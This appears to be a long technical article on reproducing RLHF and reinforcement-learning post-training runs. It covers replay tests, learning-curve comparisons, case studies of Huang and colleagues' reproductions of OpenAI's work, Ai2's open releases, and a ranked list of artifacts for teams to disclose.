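A reproduction needs the original run's starting checkpoint, reward model, data, exact version of the training code, and settings, including computed ones such as the total batch size. A name isn't enough to identify a model or dataset, because its owner can replace the files under that name. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses open checkpoints from several stages of training and lists a snapshot hash for each, which identifies one fixed version of the files.

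The next step is to evaluate the starting model with the published evaluation code. Masters and colleagues cite a case in which the same LLaMA-65B weights scored 63.7 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with one group's code and 48.8 with another's. A difference that large could hide any effect of training. If the original team released its final checkpoint, the same code should also reproduce that checkpoint's published score. If it does, any later shortfall comes from training, not the evaluation.

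If the reproducer has to retrain the reward model, its accuracy on held-out comparisons is a better figure to match than its average score, because accuracy varies less between seeds. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of each size with four seeds. The standard deviations were 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points for accuracy and 0.9 to 2.4 points for the average score.

The third step is a replay, which feeds saved data from the original run through the new code:

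1. Load the original starting weights and the saved prompts, responses and reward scores. The test needs no text generation and no reward model.
2. Compute each token's probability under the policy and the reference model, and compare the results with the saved values.
3. Compute the penalized rewards, value estimates and advantages.
4. Take one optimizer step and compare the loss, the gradient size and the new probability ratios.
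5. Continue through the remaining mini-batches and update epochs in the original order, then load the next saved batch.

The first value that differs narrows down the cause.

| First value that differs | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities before any update | Weights, tokenization, padding, sampling temperature, dropout |
| Penalized rewards | β, KL estimator, treatment of responses without an end token, reward whitening |
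| Advantages | Value-model initialization, γ, λ, whitening |
| Loss or gradient size | Loss aggregation, averaging across micro-batches |
| Ratios after one step | Learning rate, warm-up, optimizer formula |
| Ratios after later steps | Mini-batch order, clip range |

Replaying saved responses through the new code is informative only for the first few batches. After that, small numerical differences add up, and the policy being trained no longer matches the one that generated the responses. A replay also can't reveal errors in generation or in the reward model, because it uses neither.

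The fourth step, matching the learning curves, covers those parts. The new run generates and scores its own responses, and the reproducer compares reward, KL, entropy and response length with the original logs after the same number of responses. If the original team published runs from several seeds, the new curves should fall within their spread.

Only then is it worth comparing final scores, with the allowance for seed and evaluation noise described in the previous section.

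### The 2023 reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code

Huang and colleagues followed most of this order in their 2023 PyTorch version of OpenAI's first RLHF code. They aimed to match the original learning curves on two style tasks, in which GPT-2 had to continue a text with positive sentiment or vivid description.

To match the original learning curves, Huang and colleagues first had to run OpenAI's code, which was difficult after four years. The code used TensorFlow 1, which didn't work on newer A100 GPUs. It also had no gradient accumulation, so it ran out of memory on a single V100 and even on eight V100s with 16 GB each. It needed eight V100s with 32 GB each, a configuration that only Amazon rented out, for $31.21 an hour. Part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or missing, so they substituted similar public datasets, which they warn may have changed the results.

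Reading the code revealed behavior that a settings table would not list. OpenAI's code always sampled 24 tokens, even after an end token, whereas Hugging Face's library stops at the end token. Passing the library an empty end-token setting had no effect because the model's own configuration overrode it, so matching OpenAI's behavior required changing that configuration directly. OpenAI's code also gave each GPU process its own random seed but shuffled the data with the same seed in every process, which looks like a bug. When trying to match a reported training curve, it is better to copy such a bug first and fix it later.

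They then checked intermediate values. Once they handled padding correctly, their GPT-2's raw outputs matched OpenAI's to about four decimal places. In the replay, they then found the difference between PyTorch's and TensorFlow's Adam formulas, described in the section on learning rates. PyTorch's version made the variance of the log-probability changes about six times as large.

A comparison of final scores would probably have missed this problem in GPT-2, but the replay found it within two epochs.

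The new code's learning curves on both style tasks were nearly identical to the original code's, which is strong evidence that the two programs do the same thing. It is weaker evidence for the results OpenAI published in 2019, because the original code also had to run on replacement data.

Summarization went less well. OpenAI had described its trained summarizers as "smart copiers", which mostly copied relevant sentences from the article. When Huang and colleagues ran OpenAI's code, the reward rose, but the samples didn't show this behavior and the policy seemed to have overfitted. The replacement data, the seed or an unrecorded setting could each explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate these causes. Having the original code may therefore not be enough to reproduce a result. Huang and colleagues did not try to reproduce the copying with their own code, because training was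 slow and brittle. A run took almost four days, cost about $3,000 and used only about 30 percent of the GPUs' capacity.

### The 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work

In the later project, Huang and colleagues instead wanted to know whether larger models still gained more from RLHF when the base models, the tuning and the judge all changed.

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Huang and colleagues, 2024 |
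|---|---|---|
| Base models | OpenAI's own | Pythia with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters |
| Learning rate | A separate search for each stage | 3 × 10⁻⁶ in all three stages |
| Longest summary | 48 tokens | 53 tokens, with a different tokenizer |
| Main judge of summaries | People | GPT-3.5 |

The researchers used different weights and a different tokenizer from the original run, so they could not replay it and match its saved probabilities. They instead checked each training stage against the original trend. After supervised fine-tuning, larger models wrote summaries that shared more words with the reference summaries. Reward-model accuracy also rose with model size, as did the win rate against human-written summaries after PPO.

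The trend is convincing because it appears at all three stages and came from four seeds per size without a learning-rate search. The published results include the two collapsed runs with the smallest model. GPT-3.5's bias toward longer summaries doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the PPO models beat the supervised models at every relative length.

The absolute win rates, such as the best model's nearly 80 percent, aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the judges differed. Huang and colleagues also report that their two larger models beat OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint. That result is weak evidence of whether the recipes are equivalent, since both models are at least twice as large as the checkpoint.

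Reproducing a reward model's reported accuracy also requires exactly the same evaluation data. OpenAI's validation comparisons come in numbered batches, and the smallest reward model's accuracy ranged from 50.8 percent on one batch to 77.1 percent on another. Someone who tested an identical model on a different subset could therefore see a large gap in accuracy.

Huang and colleagues released checkpoints and logs for all 36 combinations of model size, training stage and seed. Anyone reproducing their work can therefore start from the same supervised model and repeat only the PPO stage. Huang and colleagues couldn't do this for every size because OpenAI had released only a few checkpoints.

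### What Tülu 3 and later open recipes release

Tülu 3, which Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) released in November 2024, comes with most of what is needed to reproduce its training, including the training data, the code for each stage and the evaluation code. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* also lists a reward model and checkpoints after each stage for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A group that can't afford to run the whole recipe can start from the DPO checkpoint and repeat only the last stage.

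Tülu 3 is an excellent open post-training recipe, but repeating it wouldn't test PPO with a learned reward model. It trains on preference data through DPO, and its last stage uses verifiable rewards.

In February 2025, Ai2 trained a new version of the 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, with GRPO. Ai2 says the new version outperforms the earlier model in almost all of its evaluations. The result shows that the code and data can support further work, but it isn't an independent reproduction, because Ai2 trained both models and changed the algorithm.

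Ai2's Olmo 3 models followed in November 2025. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes separate recipes for a reasoning model and an instruction-following model, and a third that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter article from a member of the team, lists full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs as part of the release. The logs let outsiders compare learning curves as well as final scores. Version numbers matter too, since Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 on its *Olmo 3* page only three weeks after the first release.

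A research agent trained on live web search may see different pages when someone repeats the run. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 2026) addresses this problem with a 4-billion-parameter agent trained entirely in simulated search environments that researchers can keep and run themselves. Ai2 links to the model, code and data.

Other groups release similar material. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model family released with its post-training code, preference data, and a separate repository for each post-training stage. Users must accept a usage policy before downloading the models. The *Occamy-1.0* (2026) release is more limited: its developers published their reinforcement-learning code and training recipes, but warn that it may lack services and configurations from the actual run. This may be enough to apply the method, but anyone reproducing the run would have to guess any missing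 settings.

Researchers outside Ai2 use its checkpoints. *Answering in the User's Variety*, for example, uses checkpoints from successive stages of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. Such work can show how a model's behavior changes between stages, but it doesn't test whether repeating the training from one checkpoint would produce the next. It is unclear how many outside groups have retrained Tülu 3 from its data and code.

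### What reports on large models state

Most large open-weight models come with far less information. Pan read 13 technical reports on models with at least 100 billion parameters, published between January 2025 and June 2026. He recorded each model's training framework and looked for 13 recent methods that at least three of his seven frameworks include, such as clip-higher, GSPO and truncated importance sampling.

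| Training framework | Models |
|---|---|
| AReaL | Ring-1T; Ling and Ring 2.6 |
| slime | GLM-4.5 |
| NeMo-RL | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| NeMo-Aligner (predecessor of NeMo-RL) | Llama-Nemotron |
| In-house system | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2, gpt-oss, MiniMax-M2, two LongCat models |
| Not stated | MiniMax-M1 |

None of these models was reported to have been trained with TRL, OpenRLHF or verl, so users of those libraries would have to translate the settings into their own library's equivalents even if a report listed all of them.

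Only six of the 13 reports state that training used at least one of the 13 methods. Three reports state that they used token-level loss aggregation, the most common method. No report mentions using SAPO, GDPO or REINFORCE++. One team tried truncated importance sampling as an alternative but dropped it, and no other report mentions it. Four reports mention none of the methods. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron came before most of them, Kimi K2 uses its predecessor's objective, and the gpt-oss report gives no details.

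A team may have used a method that its report doesn't mention. Teams also use their own names for similar methods. DeepSeek's "Keep Routing" reuses the expert choices made during generation, much as routing replay does. LongCat filters out prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong, as DAPO does, but samples prompts with replacement. Someone who matched these methods by name alone would miss one and might implement the other incorrectly.

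Pan didn't check whether the reports give learning rates, batch sizes or seeds, so his counts don't measure how reproducible the models are. But readers can't faithfully reproduce a run from a report that omits the framework or the loss, however many hyperparameters it lists.

### Auditing the departures from the original

Almost every reproduction differs from the original in some way. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of how theirs differed. They re-examined a claim that some hard math prompts are "unlearnable", meaning that the model occasionally solves them during training but doesn't get better at them. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and verifiable rewards, using five seeds.

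The reproduction study compared the settings that the training and evaluation commands actually used, which is more reliable than comparing the settings reported in two papers. Of 47 settings, 30 matched the original and 17 differed. The study defines four classes of difference but doesn't assign each of the 17 to a class, so the examples in the table are based on its definitions.

| Class | What it changes | Examples (reproduction, original) |
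|---|---|---|
| Direct-science | Data or response length, and so possibly the measured result | Response limit of 1,024 or 5,120 tokens; a 1,023-prompt subset or the larger dataset |
| Optimization | The updates | Batch size of 32 or 256; mini-batch size of 16 or 64; 12 or 50 epochs |
| Execution-not-invariant | How the computation fits on the hardware, with possible numerical effects | One or four GPUs per machine; micro-batch size of 2 or 32 |
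| Operational | Logging, checkpoints and evaluation frequency | A checkpoint every 40 or 20 steps |

The classes are useful because they help readers avoid treating all 17 differences as equally serious. The "execution-not-invariant" class is especially sensible because even a smaller micro-batch can change how some code averages the loss.

The optimization differences deserve more attention. The original run split each batch into four mini-batches and the reproduction splits it into two, so clipping could affect three of every four steps in the original but one of every two in the reproduction. The reproduction's mini-batches are also a quarter of the original size. The square-root scaling rule would halve the learning rate to match, but the list of differences doesn't include a learning rate change.

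Chakma and colleagues consider the response limit the most important difference, because hard problems tend to need longer answers. They therefore evaluated all 1,023 prompts again with the original limit of 5,120 tokens. The share of cut-off responses fell from 9.6 to 3.2 percent. The overlap between the sets of hard prompts at the two limits (the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.90, compared with 0.88 for two evaluations at the same limit. Changing the limit therefore changed the set no more than repeated sampling did. All the training runs used the shorter limit, so this test covers only evaluation, and Chakma and colleagues don't claim to reproduce the original training numbers.

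In the reproduction, the supposedly unlearnable prompts did improve, by 0.042 reward points per 100 steps, compared with 0.112 for learnable ones. Its shorter response limit should make hard prompts harder to learn, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. Changing only the rule for combining the five seeds' labels increased the number of prompts labeled unlearnable from 74 to 228. The reproduction thus supports a weaker claim, that models learn some prompts slowly, and casts doubt on any fixed list of such prompts.

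### Would rollout cards help?

Masters and colleagues propose publishing the responses behind a score along with the score. Their rollout card contains four kinds of information:

- the complete record of each run, including the task, the model's actions, timing and failures
- the rule that turned these records into a score
- a "drops manifest", which lists the data that the rule ignored or excluded
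- any restrictions on the release, such as redactions for privacy

The standard addresses a gap in reporting, since none of the 50 audited projects reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Scoring rules can also change conclusions. On τ-bench, a test of tool use, switching graders changed scores for the same saved outputs by up to 16.9 points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

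The largest reported effect was a drop from 34.2 to 13.3 percent in scores for the same machine-learning competition entries, when the requirement changed from beating the median to winning a gold medal. These are openly different definitions of success, so the drop is weak evidence about hidden scoring choices. On tests with a single short output, alternative scoring code changed results by only 0.6 to 1.0 points. RLHF on chat answers is probably between these two kinds of task in its sensitivity to scoring, since it depends on a judge but rarely on a long series of actions.

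Rollout cards were designed for evaluating agents. Reproducing a training run from them also requires the sampled token IDs, their probabilities at generation, the raw reward-model scores and the number of optimizer steps already applied to the policy. The format allows extra fields, so a library could add these and use one file for both evaluation and replay.

Masters and colleagues made the 21 example exports themselves, so it isn't yet known whether other teams would make the effort to produce their own. They also acknowledge that cards can't prevent selective reporting, since a team could still publish a complete and accurate card for only the seed with the best results.

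### What to disclose, in order of value

The RLHF items below are in order of difficulty to replace, hardest first. The storage estimates assume that each token's ID and two probabilities take 4 bytes each.

| Release | What it makes possible | Cost to the original team |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starting model, reward model and data, each with a hash | Training from the same inputs | Mostly permissions |
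| 2. Code version, launch command, full printed settings, GPU count and software versions | Running the same recipe without guessing | A few text files |
| 3. Evaluation code, with the answers and judge's verdicts for the starting and final models | Separating evaluation errors from training errors | Usually a few megabytes |
| 4. The first few rollout batches, with probabilities, raw scores and metrics after each step | A replay | About 0.3 MB per batch of 512 short summaries |
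| 5. Logs and seeds for every run, including failures | Comparing learning curves | Small |
| 6. A checkpoint after each stage | Repeating one stage alone | About 260 GB in 16-bit format for the 36 checkpoints of Huang and colleagues |
| 7. Number of tuning runs and known departures from earlier recipes | Judging whether a comparison is fair | A paragraph or table |
| 8. All rollouts, with counts of dropped responses | New analyses of the run | About 0.6 GB for a million summaries, or 96 GB for a million 8,000-token answers |

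A team with little time should at least provide the second item, which takes minutes to save during the run and may be impossible to reconstruct later. Teams are most likely to overlook the fourth item, although it takes little effort and locates errors more precisely than any item below it.

Publication rules don't require most of this. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, encourages authors to release code but accepts "No" as a checklist answer unless the code is central to the contribution. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) answers "Yes" but only plans to release the complete code after acceptance. Chakma and colleagues also promise to release their code and rollouts after acceptance. Readers can't yet check the work in such papers. Pan, by contrast, archived his data and code with a permanent identifier when he posted his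 report.

### Compute, private data and aging software

Few groups can afford to repeat a large run, however well its developers document it, but several of the checks in this list need little compute. A replay needs only a few batches and no text generation, and stage checkpoints let a group repeat one stage instead of all of them. Small models also reduce the hardware needed. Chakma and colleagues ran all their GPU experiments on one consumer card with 24 GB of memory, and most runs took 16 to 24 hours. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) offers five open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters for research on modest hardware.

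Problems can be milder or worse in a small run than in a large one, though. The Adam problem was mild in GPT-2 but serious in GPT-2 XL, while over-optimization ruined two of the smallest Pythia runs but not the runs with larger models. A small reproduction can test the code and the general claim, but it can't confirm a large model's score.

Private data is a more serious obstacle. Preference comparisons may contain users' conversations, and no public substitute can show what the private data contributed. A company could still release the reward model without the comparisons, or list what it withheld, as a drops manifest does. It could also publish a companion run that uses the same code and settings on public data. Pan similarly suggests that researchers who want libraries to adopt their methods provide a configuration, a seed and a short run on a public model. A companion run would expose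 errors in the code and give outsiders curves to match, but they still could not verify the private run's score.

A program may stop running long before its output becomes unreadable, which is a reason to save more numbers. A container, which packages a program with its libraries, would have preserved OpenAI's version of TensorFlow but not the GPUs it needed. A judge model available only through a company's servers can also disappear, so the list includes its verdicts. Researchers can still use the prompts, responses and rewards that Huang and colleagues saved in 2023 to test new code on any current GPU. OpenAI could have saved the same few files during the original run, when it had the hardware and the complete data.
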